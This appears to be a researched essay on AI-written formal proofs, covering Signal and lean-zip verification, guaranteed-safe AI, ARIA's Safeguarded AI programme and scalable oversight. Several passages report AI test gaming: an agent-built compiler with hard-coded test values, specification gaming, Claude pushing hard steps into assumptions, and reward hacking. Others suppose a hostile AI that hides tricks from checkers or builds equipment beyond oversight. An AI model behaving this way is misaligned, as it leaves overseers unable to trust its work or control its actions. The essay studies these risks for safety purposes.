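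Some evidence comes from a larger project that de Moura described in a talk in May 2026. Ilya Sergey, a computer scientist, used Claude to verify a safety check in Move, a language for programs that handle money on blockchains. He proved that any program that passes the check avoids a set of errors when it runs. The work took 27 working days and produced 39,000 lines of Lean. Without AI, it would have taken an estimated five to six months, perhaps four or five times as long. Sergey still had to supply ideas where the proof needed a new strategy.

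The speed-up is recent. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes an attempt in 2025 to formalize an old paper about programs that do several things at once. Claude often completed difficult steps, but the expert using it thought the work took longer than it would have by hand. The worst mistakes were rare misunderstandings that Lean didn't detect. Claude would write a misunderstanding into a comment, then later read the comment and treat it as correct.

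Benchmark scores from 2025 were also low. *May June 2025 progress in guaranteed safe AI* (2025) reports results on VERINA, a set of programming tasks in Lean. The best model wrote correct code for 61.4% of the tasks and a correct specification for 51.0%, but a successful proof for only 3.6%. On CLEVER, a similar benchmark of 161 problems, every method struggled to produce code with a complete proof. Less than a year later, Claude had finished the main lean-zip theorem, so these scores are a poor guide to current models. Ehrenborg has since assembled a much larger collection of 7,141 examples in Lean and more than 5,000 in two other verification languages.

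Companies now use AI to help write proofs about code they depend on. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes proofs about the company's main cryptographic library, which engineers are rewriting in Rust. The first algorithms Microsoft released with proofs are SHA-3, which produces digital fingerprints of data, and ML-KEM, which two parties use to agree on a secret key. AI agents write some of the proofs. Standards bodies have already published exact descriptions of both algorithms, which makes cryptography one of the easier fields to specify.

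### Signal's encryption code

The most ambitious work so far is on Signal, a messaging app with more than 100 million users. In 2025 the company Cryspen helped Signal verify part of the code for a new encryption method. Bhargavan wrote in *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* (2025) that verifying Signal's full codebase was "still some distance away".

In April 2026, Signal, the Beneficial AI Foundation and Lean's developers announced Signal Shot, a public project to verify Signal's protocol (its rules for exchanging keys and messages) and the Rust code that implements it. *Open tools and standards for scaling software verification* (Tegmark, 2026) sets out the plan. Participants first prove that the protocol protects messages from an attacker and that individual Rust functions do what they should. They then prove that the functions follow the protocol. Later work covers how the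 app manages conversations and how different protocols combine. In Tegmark's slides, people are responsible for the specifications, and coding agents may write the proofs.

Less than seven months later, Google DeepMind announced proofs that make this connection for one-to-one chats. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a person guides one AI agent in writing the specification. A team of other agents then works on the proofs unaided, and the system accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel checks it against the approved specification.

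The theorems are about the machine code of libsignal, Signal's main encryption library. They cover how two people start a chat and how their devices keep changing the keys. Among other things, they guarantee that someone who steals today's keys can't read earlier messages, and that the conversation becomes private again once the devices have changed keys.

The project took four weeks, according to a Wired article quoted in Schneier's *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (2026). The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. The company's announcement, Kohli and Chaudhuri's *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (2026), gives the figure as "over three million", perhaps because the company counted something different. The code is 560 KB, according to Antipov's *Шифрование Signal прошло математическую проверку Google. Но вопросы к безопасности остались* (2026).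 Each instruction on this type of processor takes four bytes, so if the code is all instructions, the agents wrote about 45 lines of proof per instruction.

EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) points out that the proofs cover a small test program built around libsignal, not the whole library. According to *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code*, they also exclude group chats, the phone apps, key generation, and side-channel attacks, in which someone learns a secret from, say, how long a calculation takes. If a phone generated predictable keys, an attacker could read the messages even though every theorem was true.

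The anoni.net community (2026) adds Signal's servers to the list in a news article on the work. By 14 November, the community had found no outside reproduction of the proofs. DeepMind has published the Lean code, so others can run the checks themselves.

The statements take more work to read than the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is one line. The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specification and processor description, and Lean can't check whether those lines are right. An expert reading 100 lines an hour would need 260 hours, or six and a half working weeks. Part of this work would help with other programs, since the description of the processor doesn't depend on Signal.

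DeepMind also tested the specification by running the system on old versions of Signal's code with known security flaws. The system identified the flaws and showed that those versions couldn't be verified. This rules out a specification so weak that any code would satisfy it. The test is weaker evidence that the specification would catch kinds of flaw nobody has thought of, because the researchers already knew about the old ones. The system found no new flaws in the current code.

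### Why specifications are harder than theorem statements

A formal theorem can misstate the original claim, but that claim is at least written down, whereas most software has no written statement of what it should do. Users often discover what they expect from a program only when it does something else. For example, nobody told lean-zip's agents that the archive reader should not rely on a stated file size of several exabytes. Any programmer would agree with that requirement, but someone has to think of it before the program can be checked against it.

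People may also disagree about what a program should do. De Moura gives the example of a voting system, whose specification reflects values as well as logic. A formal specification doesn't settle such a disagreement, but it lets everyone see what the designers chose. Harms that depend on people or the physical world raise further problems, because the specification must describe more than the program.

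A successful proof is also weaker evidence that the statement is right for software than for mathematics. An unexpectedly short proof of a famous theorem is a sign that the statement may be wrong, but nobody knows how hard a proof about a new program should be. An AI that writes both the program and the proof can also change the program until it fits a poor specification, even if the result is a compression program that doesn't make data smaller.

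Even experts get specifications wrong. Sergey's group used Veil, a tool built on Lean, to verify Rabia, a method that lets many computers agree on a result even when some fail. According to de Moura, the group found an inconsistency in an earlier verification of Rabia that two other tools had missed.

Software, unlike a proved theorem, also keeps changing, and a proof about a program applies only to the version it describes. In slides from June 2026, Lean's developers recall that proofs about whole programs with an earlier tool, Z3, were too brittle because a minor edit to the code could break them. Proofs about machine code have a similar weakness because each new version of the program has different instructions.

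Keeping proofs up to date as code changes looks manageable so far. Cryspen's checks run automatically whenever someone changes the part of Signal's code they cover, and flag any change that breaks a proof. Microsoft's engineers keep adding faster versions of their cryptography for particular processors, but Son Ho, who works on the proofs, says "We are verifying code faster than we can write it." In these cases, though, the specification mostly stays the same while the code gets faster. If a program's purpose changes, someone has to work out the new requirements before AI can help with the proof.

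De Moura suggests using a slow, simple program as the specification for a fast, complicated one, which avoids writing some specifications from scratch. In a talk in March 2026, he wrote a three-line function that applies an operation to every item in a branching structure. He then asked AI for a version that wouldn't run out of memory on very deep structures, with a proof that it gives the same results. The AI produced 70 lines of code and proof without supervision. To trust them, a person has to read only the three-line version and the statement that the two versions give the same results.

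Amazon does something similar with Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what. Its engineers wrote a model of Cedar in Lean that is about a tenth the size of the Rust program that customers use, and proved facts about the model, including that any rule forbidding a request overrides the rules that allow it. They haven't proved that the Rust program matches the model, so they run both on about 100 million random inputs every night and compare the answers. Amazon won't release a new version unless the model, proofs and tests are all up to date.

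### What tests and reviewers still catch

Cedar combines proof with testing because each catches faults that the other misses. Human reviewers catch others again:

| Fault | Testing | Human review | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong result on a rare input | Only if a test uses that input | Easy to miss | Caught if the specification covers it |
| Running time that reveals a secret | Hard to notice | Hard to notice | Caught if the model includes timing |
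| Bug in the compiler or runtime | Possible, because tests run the real program | Unlikely, because reviewers read the source code | Caught only if the proof covers the machine code |
| Missing or mistaken requirement | Missed if the tests share the mistake | The best chance | Missed, unless writing the specification exposes it |
| Code that is hard to maintain | Missed | Usually noticed | Missed |

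Review and testing miss a lot. Heartbleed, a bug in the encryption library OpenSSL that exposed the private data of millions of people, went unnoticed for two years. Testing AI-written code has a further problem, because an AI that can see the tests can write code that passes them and does little else. De Moura says that a C compiler Anthropic's agents built in two weeks contains fixed values that satisfy its tests but wouldn't work for other programs.

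De Moura's claim that "A proof cannot be gamed" in this way is true of the proof if the kernel is sound, but an AI can still game the specification. The compressor that changes nothing passes a round-trip check, just as the C compiler passed its tests. A specification does cover every input, though, so an AI has to find a weakness in the requirement itself and can't just memorize the tested cases.

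AI also reduces the work of testing. Trail of Bits' *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026) describes how a model set up several fuzzers for the original C version of zlib. People had been fuzzing zlib for years, but the model found bugs that appear only when the operating system can't accept data as fast as zlib sends it. A proof about zlib's source code might have missed these bugs if it assumed that the operating system completes every write immediately. Microsoft also regards testing and auditing as essential for its verified cryptography.

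Reviewers are most useful for judging whether a program serves its purpose. A person who knows why a company wants a program can notice that it solves the wrong problem, even if it solves that problem flawlessly. If reviewers could rely on proofs to find wrong results and memory errors, they would have more time for this, but they would have to read specifications instead of code.

### Partial specifications

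Optimists reply that proof is useful even without a complete specification. Galois's *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that a proof can remove entire classes of security flaws before a program is used, and that the main obstacle has been cost.

Memory safety is the clearest example. A program is memory-safe if it never reads or writes outside the memory it is allowed to use. Attackers exploit violations to steal data or take over a machine. The requirement doesn't depend on what users want from a program. It is the same for a compressor, a web browser and a medical device, so experts can write it once and check it carefully, as with the safety policies of Necula and Lee.

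Rust already enforces most of this automatically, but programmers can mark parts of a program as "unsafe" and take responsibility for those parts themselves. In a talk in April 2026, de Moura said that such code accounts for about two thirds of the vulnerabilities in Rust software. A team at Google is building a tool, Anneal, that lets programmers state why each unsafe part is safe and prove it in Lean. If proofs removed all of these vulnerabilities, about a third would remain.

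These proofs can be small. When a program accesses an array, Rust normally checks that the position exists and stops the program if it doesn't. Programmers had skipped this check in one place in a Rust version of the JPEG-XL image format. Jonathan Protzenko, also at Google, proved that the position used there is always valid, so the check is unnecessary. ImperialViolet's decompressor has a similar proof that a block of data is never empty when the program reads its first byte.

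Cryspen began with a requirement of this type for Signal. It proved that the new code never panics, which is Rust's term for stopping abruptly after an error. Even if a panic leaks nothing, an attacker who can cause one at will can stop people from using the program.

The case for starting with partial specifications is strong, because they avoid the hardest part of the problem. People can state them briefly, reuse them and keep them when the rest of the program changes. The lean-zip test also supports this approach, since 106 million runs turned up no memory errors in the program's own code. But proving that a program is memory-safe and never panics doesn't show that it does its job, since a program that does nothing has both properties. These properties also leave security gaps. The ZIP file that claimed to contain several exabytes crashed the archive reader without corrupting memory, so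 a proof of memory safety wouldn't have prevented the crash.

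## What would guaranteed-safe AI need beyond cheap proofs?

Proofs about lean-zip and Signal cover what a program does with data. Some researchers also want developers to supply proofs about how an AI system affects people and the physical world. They call this guaranteed-safe AI, and in their proposals a developer needs two things besides the proof.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

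Developers mostly assess AI models by testing them. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that tests can't justify enough confidence in a dangerous system. Evaluators examined ChatGPT for months before its release, and users found ways around its safeguards within a day. Test results can also go out of date. A self-driving car may cover a million miles safely, but its record won't predict much if other drivers start to behave more aggressively around such cars. The researchers want the most dangerous AI systems to meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear plants. A developer would need three parts:

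- **A world model**, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
- **A safety specification**, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- **A verifier**, which produces a proof or another quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification, assuming that the world model is right.

Tegmark and Omohundro's *Provably safe systems* (2023) had already proposed building such checks into hardware. Drones, DNA synthesizers and the chips that run AI would act only when given a proof that the action follows the rules. Nobody would need to trust the AI that wrote the proof, just as Lean's kernel checks a proof the same way no matter who wrote it.

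Dalrymple and colleagues also give a formal definition. The AI system is a policy, which takes everything the system has seen and done so far and gives the probability of each possible next action. The world model takes a state of the world and an action, and gives the probabilities of what happens next. Sometimes nobody knows those probabilities, for example when the outcome depends on a person's choice. The model can then list a whole set of possibilities, and the guarantee has to hold for all of them. If the specification concerns the chance of harm, the guarantee has this form:

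P(the system violates the specification) ≤ δ, for every possibility that the world model allows

Here δ is the largest risk that society will accept, such as one in a million per year. A proof that the system can never violate the specification corresponds to δ = 0.

The researchers grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Part | Lowest level | A middle level | Highest level |
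|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | None, so assumptions stay hidden in the training data | 3: a model of causes and probabilities that human experts have fully audited | 5: no model, because the specification covers every possible world |
| Specification (0–7) | None | 3: hand-written rules for a few properties that are fairly easy to formalize | 7: everything that people might want, in all contexts |
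| Verifier (0–10) | No quantitative guarantee | 4: automated tests that adapt to the system's responses | 10: a guaranteed limit on the risk, with a proof short enough for people to read |

A strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. A level 8 verifier runs tests and calculates how much they leave uncovered, and a level 9 verifier gives an upper bound on the true risk. One system can mix levels, for instance by using a strict model for its sensors and a looser one for the people around it.

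### What the Fermat run contributes

In 2024 Dalrymple and colleagues, who support guaranteed-safe AI, wrote that guaranteeing fairly simple properties of software imposed "a very high burden" because it took highly specialized work. They hoped that AI could do most of that work.

Their paper and Tegmark and Omohundro's both predate Claude's Fermat proof, so any lesson from the run for guaranteed-safe AI is an inference, and it concerns the verifier. Tegmark and Omohundro describe finding a proof as a search in which the number of candidates grows exponentially with the proof's length. If each of 100 steps offered two choices, there would be about 10³⁰ candidates. Splitting the proof into two halves of 50 steps would leave about 2 × 10¹⁵ in total. Claude's agents split their proof into 29,511 theorems, which shows that AI can use this strategy on a large scale.

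A 13-million-line proof would count as level 9 rather than level 10, since nobody can read it all. Dalrymple and colleagues consider level 9 sufficient for a formal proof, because people only need to understand the small program that checks it.

The run provides no evidence about the other two parts, the world model and the specification. Fermat's Last Theorem needs no world model because it is about whole numbers rather than physical systems, which can wear out or behave unexpectedly. Mathematicians had also agreed on the theorem's statement centuries earlier, so the specification was already settled.

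### A drug pump with a valid proof

Suppose a hospital pump gives a painkiller in pulses of up to 0.5 mg, no more than one a minute, and a patient must not get more than 10 mg in an hour. A sensor measures the flow. The controller adds up the sensor's readings since the hour began and allows another pulse only if the total is 9 mg or less. The engineers' world model assumes that the sensor always registers at least 95% of the true amount. In Lean, with amounts in micrograms (thousandths of a milligram), the safety theorem is:

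```lean
theorem dose_safe (delivered reading pulse : Nat)
    (sensor : 95 * delivered ≤ 100 * reading)
    (rule : reading ≤ 9000)
    (small : pulse ≤ 500) :
    delivered + pulse ≤ 10000 := by omega
```

The hypothesis `sensor` is the world model's assumption, `rule` describes when the controller allows a pulse, and the conclusion is the safety specification. The tactic `omega` does the arithmetic. When the reading is 9 mg, the true amount is at most 9 ÷ 0.95, or about 9.47 mg, so another pulse brings it to about 9.97 mg at most. The total starts at zero and rises only when the controller allows a pulse, so it never passes 10 mg.

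Now suppose the sensor deteriorates and registers only 80% of the flow. After the patient has received 11 mg, the reading is 8.8 mg, so the controller allows another pulse and the patient gets 11.5 mg. The theorem is still true and Lean still accepts its proof, because the theorem only covers sensors that satisfy the first hypothesis. Checking the proof with more kernels would not detect the sensor fault.

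The specification also has a fault. The doctors meant the limit to apply to any 60-minute period, but the engineers formalized it as a limit for each hour on the clock. The controller starts a new total every hour, so even with a perfect sensor it could give 19 pulses just before three o'clock and another 19 just after. The patient would get 19 mg in 38 minutes.

Engineers can allow for the chance that a world model is wrong. In an example from Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a system that is provably safe in the model stays safe for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If the pump's sensor assumption has a one in 100,000 chance of failing each hour, the pump has at least a 99% chance of staying safe for 1,000 hours. If the chance of failure is one in 1,000, the guaranteed chance drops to 37%. Lean can check the calculation,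 but people have to test real sensors to find out which value of ε is right.

Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend monitoring the system while it runs for signs that the world model is wrong, with a backup that can take over safely. The pump could weigh the drug bag and switch to a slow, fixed rate if the weight and the flow sensor disagreed. This would catch the faulty sensor but not a bag with the drug at twice the intended strength, because the two measurements would still agree.

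Such assumptions may become a bigger concern as proofs get easier to produce. A bad definition of "modular" couldn't make Fermat's Last Theorem false, but a safety theorem depends on its world model, and a wrong model can make the proof easier. The pump's engineers would have had less to prove had they assumed a perfect sensor. In Ilin's plasma project, Claude tended to move difficult steps into the assumptions, and an AI under pressure to produce a safety proof might do the same with assumptions about the world. Ammann (2026), in *Safeguarded AI*, expects that as AI takes over the proofs, trust will depend on specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully.

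### Can anyone model the world well enough?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that no physical product in use comes with a formal guarantee about its effects in the world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to check the landing software for internal faults, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about 20% of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

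Dickson thinks the AI risks that matter most are much harder to model than a landing. To predict whether a new virus would harm people, he says, a verifier would need to simulate the virus in a human body for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes, and the human body has about 36 trillion cells. The model would also need accurate starting data. Google researchers spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes, so a map of the whole brain would need about 1.4 million petabytes.

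*Formal Verification is Overrated*, a critique on the website of the AI safety organization FAR.AI, makes a similar point about DNA. It suggests that a full model would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

One reader objected that Dickson had attacked an exaggerated version of the proposal. A DNA synthesizer could come with a proof that it never makes certain known pathogens, which requires a list of forbidden sequences but no simulation of the body. This is a good reply for known pathogens, but the list would miss a new virus designed by AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* also includes the ambitious version that Dickson attacked. One of its examples is a system that rejects any sequence that could be used to harm human health, with a world model of how molecular structure relates to disease.

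Omohundro replied more broadly in the LessWrong discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that people cross some five million bridges with confidence because engineers have reliable rules for designing them. If an AI designed a bridge, Lean could confirm that the design followed every rule. But the proof wouldn't show that the bridge will stand. For that, we also need to know that the rules work, which engineers learned partly from failures. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, compared with less than 0.4% per decade later. Nobody wants to learn the rules for highly capable AI from that many failures. A hostile AI or a human attacker might also search for gaps in the rules deliberately, which the natural forces on a bridge don't do.

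But a world model doesn't need to predict everything. The pump theorem holds however often a patient presses the button for more painkiller, so the engineers don't need a theory of how patients behave. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest doing the same for human behavior in general, by proving safety for every behavior in some wide range. In the same LessWrong discussion, Omohundro gives an example from physics. You can prove that the total energy of a weight on an ideal spring stays constant, and so bound how far the weight can travel, without simulating its movement. Another participant doubted that anything as neat exists for a complex neural network.

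Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out a complicated plan to harm people, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the AI only needs to predict the results of one plan that works, while the verifier has to cover every plan the AI might try. Their other general reply is more convincing. Every method of making AI safe depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least lets other people examine those assumptions. That is a good reason to write world models, but it doesn't ensure that they are accurate.

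Dickson accepts that AI will help with finding proofs but sees much less evidence that it will help with modelling. The Fermat result fits the first claim but doesn't test the second. Google DeepMind's work on Signal is slightly better evidence that AI will help with modelling, because an AI agent helped write the specification and the proofs include a description of the processor. But people designed the processor to follow written rules, so it is much easier to describe than a virus in a human body.

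Even a perfect model of a machine doesn't show that the machine in front of you is the one in the proof. Dickson points out that a buyer can't easily rule out a hidden back door or a manufacturing defect, and a chatbot's users can't see which system is answering them. Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware that detects tampering and erases its secret keys. Ammann treats the general problem as unsolved.

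### Writing down what counts as harm

Dalrymple and colleagues outline a causal definition of harm. Every outcome gets a score between 0 and 1, and a default score represents what normally happens. An action causes harm if it leads to an outcome that scores below the default and a different action would have led to a better outcome.

The definition is precise, but someone still has to choose the scores. Suppose the pump withholds a pulse and leaves a patient in pain. The pump has caused harm if the default is a comfortable patient, but it may not have if the default is a patient without a pump. The researchers regard their definition as a starting point and say that applying it in a complex world model is "to put it mildly, a challenge".

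Engineers can use a proxy for harm that is easier to measure, such as milligrams per hour for the pump. But 10 mg may be safe for one patient and dangerous for another. An AI system that is good at pursuing its goals may also find actions that satisfy the proxy but still hurt people. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target.

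A commenter on Dickson's post explains why harm to others is particularly hard to specify, even when only software is involved. A programmer can specify what a program should do and prove that it always does it. But proving that the program will never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database, through a series of ordinary requests, would require covering the code of every system the program might contact. That code at least exists in exact form, whereas nobody has an exact description of human biology.

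### Proving things about neural networks

The AI systems that most worry people are large neural networks, whose structure makes them hard to verify. Programmers build ordinary software from functions with known purposes, so a verifier can prove a fact about each function and combine the results. Training sets a network's numbers automatically, without labelling what any of them are for. Tegmark and Omohundro call the inner workings of language models "far too messy" for easy verification, and expect that the powerful AI systems people eventually prove safe will generally not be neural networks.

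They would use neural networks to discover methods, then have AI rewrite those methods as ordinary code with proofs. A network might explain its own methods, or a second AI might work them out by studying the network's internal structure. They acknowledge that an AI may need human-level intelligence before it can put all its knowledge into code, and that the safety method might then come too late.

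Ammann describes another approach for networks that control physical systems, called neural certificates. For a power grid, one type works as follows:

1. An AI assigns a risk score of 0 or more to every state of the grid. Any state in which the grid has failed must score at least 1.
2. A checker confirms that from every working state, the average score after the controller's next action is no higher than the current score.
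3. The chance that the grid ever fails is then no higher than its starting score.

If the starting score is 0.001, for example, the grid has at most a one in 1,000 chance of failing. If the chance were 1%, the average score would eventually have to reach at least 0.01, but it can never rise above 0.001. The checker only has to consider one step from each state instead of every possible future. Finding the scores is the hard part, and AI can do it by training another network. The check still has to cover every state and the controller network's response to it, and the result depends on the model of the grid.

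For many tasks, nobody needs to verify the network. The pump theorem holds no matter who or what asks for a pulse. A very large AI model could decide when the patient needs more painkiller, and the simple controller would still enforce the limit. Ammann's plan for physical systems similarly combines a main controller, a monitor that watches it and a backup controller, and the proof covers the three working together. Tegmark and Omohundro would go further and require an untrusted AI to submit a proof with each action or design.

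Checking an AI's outputs can be much easier than understanding how it produces them. For example, Dalrymple and colleagues note that the rules of chess are far simpler than a program that plays well. You could therefore check that every move is legal without knowing how the program chose it.

This is the best answer to the difficulty of verifying large networks, but it has limits:

- **A safe output may be useless.** A pump that never gives any painkiller satisfies the theorem.
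- **Someone has to specify what a bad output is.** Dickson's example is misinformation. The effect of a chatbot's answer depends on who reads it and where they repeat it, and a genuine photograph can mislead people if someone presents it out of context.
- **The check covers only actions that pass through it.** In the LessWrong discussion, a commenter suggested that a hostile AI could build its own equipment in a hidden place. Omohundro agreed that this could be a huge problem, and said his long-term designs would require every AI to operate under one proven infrastructure.

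According to the critique on FAR.AI's website, formally verified tools are welcome but are not a substitute for work on AI safety, and building only such tools instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive. Using a capable model behind a verified controller partly avoids that objection, at least where the model has a narrow task.

### Does undecidability rule it out?

*The Verification Gap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that mathematics rules out universal verification of AI safety. It cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will behave in a particular way. If "never causes harm" is such a behavior, no algorithm can determine for every AI system whether it is safe.

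Omohundro replies that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary programs, because they can design systems whose safety they can prove. A checker that requires a safety proof only checks whether the proof is valid, so it doesn't need to determine whether an arbitrary program is safe. It rejects any program that comes without a valid proof, including some safe ones. Rice's theorem rules out a perfect safety test for all programs, but it doesn't prevent a developer from proving that a particular system is safe.

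Tegmark and Omohundro go too far in the other direction, because failing to find a proof doesn't show that a system is unsafe. They argue that because computers have a finite number of states, any safety property without a proof can be violated, and a powerful AI may find out how. In principle, you can check a finite machine by listing its states. But 1,000 bits of memory have about 10³⁰¹ possible states, so a proof can exist and still be far too long for anyone to find or store.

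The length of proofs and the time needed to find them are thus more serious obstacles than undecidability. Young reports in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that even simplified forms of an AI checking the meaning of its own output are NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Typical cases may still be fast, and Tegmark and Omohundro point out that existing programs often solve practical NP-complete problems well. Reducing the compute needed for proof search helps, but no reduction will help in every case.

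*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a different objection from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who says a safety proof could lose its relevance when physicists next revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues would also require the system to stay within conditions where current physics is known to be accurate. They concede that physics alone can't settle whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells. For a drug pump, a worn sensor is a much more likely problem than a revision to physics.

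### How Safeguarded AI changed course

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is putting £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme based on these ideas. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. It began in mid-2024 and should finish at the end of 2027.

Under the original plan, one group of researchers would build languages and software for writing world models and checking proofs, a second would train specialized AI to use them, and a third would apply the results to real systems. By April 2025, nine teams were working on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). Ammann, who has since succeeded Dalrymple as director, says ARIA hoped successful demonstrations would build agreement that powerful AI should run only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does.

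ARIA has since changed much of this plan. In November 2025 it cancelled the work on specialized AI and moved the £18 million for it to the software tools. Dalrymple says in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every recent leading model had been more capable than he expected, so ordinary models would probably soon have most of the abilities the programme needed. ARIA later dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications and chose to focus on cybersecurity. By May 2026, Ammann thought timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, and the programme's aim had shifted to making society more resilient.

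The tools are still in development. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the theory work is meant to produce a dissertation-length definition of languages for world models, specifications and proof certificates. By September 2026 some of the theory projects had closed and others were continuing. Ammann also plans a database in which AI agents can store a theorem only if it comes with a valid proof.

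Building a world model can take a lot of work. To model the supply of medicines, one of the application teams, at the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 professionals in the industry, then built a library of mathematical models of how supply chains work. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the team is now working with companies to build and test systems based on this research. AI can speed up the proofs in such a project, but the team had to learn much of what it needed from people in the industry.

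As of late 2026, ARIA is funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. According to *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, ARIA planned for teams to work in eight-week sprints with whatever AI they could get, so that they could adjust their goals as models improved. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* funding notice adds that a separate team would use AI tools to attack the verified products. Such attacks can expose a wrong assumption that the proof doesn't test.

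Cybersecurity is a sensible place to use cheap proofs because engineers can describe a computer and an attacker's abilities far more exactly than they can describe a patient. As a precedent, Ammann cites an earlier American military programme in which verified software, including the seL4 kernel, withstood sustained attacks on real systems, one of them a crewed helicopter.

ARIA attributes the changes to the speed of AI progress and doesn't say that modelling physical systems proved too hard. But the new plan does less to test Dickson's main objection. The existing physical projects will run to their scheduled end, and ARIA has considered extending a few of them. Ammann still hopes to move on to power grids and medical devices as the tools improve.

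## Can proof checking help people supervise more capable AI?

Lean users accepted Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis before anyone fully understood it. People would like to be equally sure of a contract or an experimental plan written by an AI, but these rarely come with a proof that Lean can check. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes scalable oversight as the problem of "how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger AI system".

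Developers train models partly by rewarding answers that people, or other AI models, rate highly. If the raters can't tell a correct answer from a convincing mistake, they will rate both highly, and the model may learn to be convincing instead of correct. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted.

### Is checking easier than producing?

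Many proposals for scalable oversight depend on checking work being easier than doing it. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the example of sudoku, which can take a long time to solve but almost no time to check. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, applies the idea to code in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. People are bad at finding subtle bugs in a large program, but if a second AI points to a possible bug, they can tell much more easily whether it is real.

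Formal proof is the clearest case. Lean's kernel goes through a finished proof once, so its work grows roughly with the proof's length, while the number of candidates a search might have to consider grows exponentially. Claude's agents took eleven days to find their Fermat proof, and a large computer can recheck it in under six hours. The kernel's result also doesn't depend on the author's honesty. An AI can't deceive its supervisors with a valid proof of a statement they chose and understood, because the statement is then true.

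John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, doubts that checking is easier in general. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he guesses that this doubt explains much of his disagreement with Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who proposed the debate method described below. If checking is usually easy, people can safely delegate a lot of work to AI.

Checking a solution is not always easier than producing one. For example, it is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no method can determine for every program whether it stops. The belief that checking is easier comes largely from studying NP, a class that by definition includes only problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

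One reply, similar to Omohundro's answer to the argument from Rice's theorem, is that a supervisor can ask for a program that obviously stops and send back anything unclear. But a hostile author can write a program that only seems to stop, and the checker has to catch every such trick because the author needs only one to work.

A second AI could look for the trick, as Leike suggests. Supporters point to contests for C programs with deliberately hidden flaws, where even laypeople can quickly recognize some of the flaws once someone points them out. Sceptics answer that people would rarely notice the cases where they fail to recognize a flaw even after hearing about it, and that juries are unreliable despite hearing both sides. Attacking a running program can settle a dispute about whether it has a flaw, but nobody wants to test a claim about dangerous AI that way.

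The counterexample rules out a general law, but for supervision, only the properties people care about need to be checkable. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) is very optimistic about this, arguing that if most of what people care about can be expressed mathematically, much of oversight comes down to whether they are asking the right question. It includes love among the things mathematics might describe. The Fermat run, four months later, supported the view that AI can supply the proofs, but it didn't test how much of what people care about can be expressed mathematically.

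### Saving experts' time without a formal proof

Human experts still have to judge AI research that nobody has formalized, and they don't have time to read all of it. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) built a filter called OSVerify to reduce how much experts have to read. Correct solutions to hard problems are rare, so the filter should almost never discard one. Within that limit, it should reject as many wrong solutions as possible, which is why the researchers call the method one-sided.

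An AI model looks for possible errors in the whole solution, then in smaller and smaller parts. It then examines each suspected error separately, 16 times, to decide whether the error is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. This separates finding an error from confirming it, as in Leike's example.

The researchers tested OSVerify on research-level mathematics problems, using the model gpt-oss-120b. When allowed to reject at most 5% of correct solutions, OSVerify rejected 58% of the wrong ones, or 62% after extra training in confirming errors. When the same model instead voted 16 times on each whole solution, it rejected only 36%.

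If one solution in 100 were correct, experts would read about 68 solutions for each correct one they found with voting, 45 with OSVerify and 40 with the trained version. These figures may be optimistic, because the researchers used the test problems to choose the cut-off for rejecting a solution.

With stronger models, OSVerify found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints that the researchers gave it. Human experts confirmed the mistakes, though the papers' main conclusions still held after revision. OSVerify also found a mistake that people and 12 rounds of AI review had missed in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for more than 50 years.

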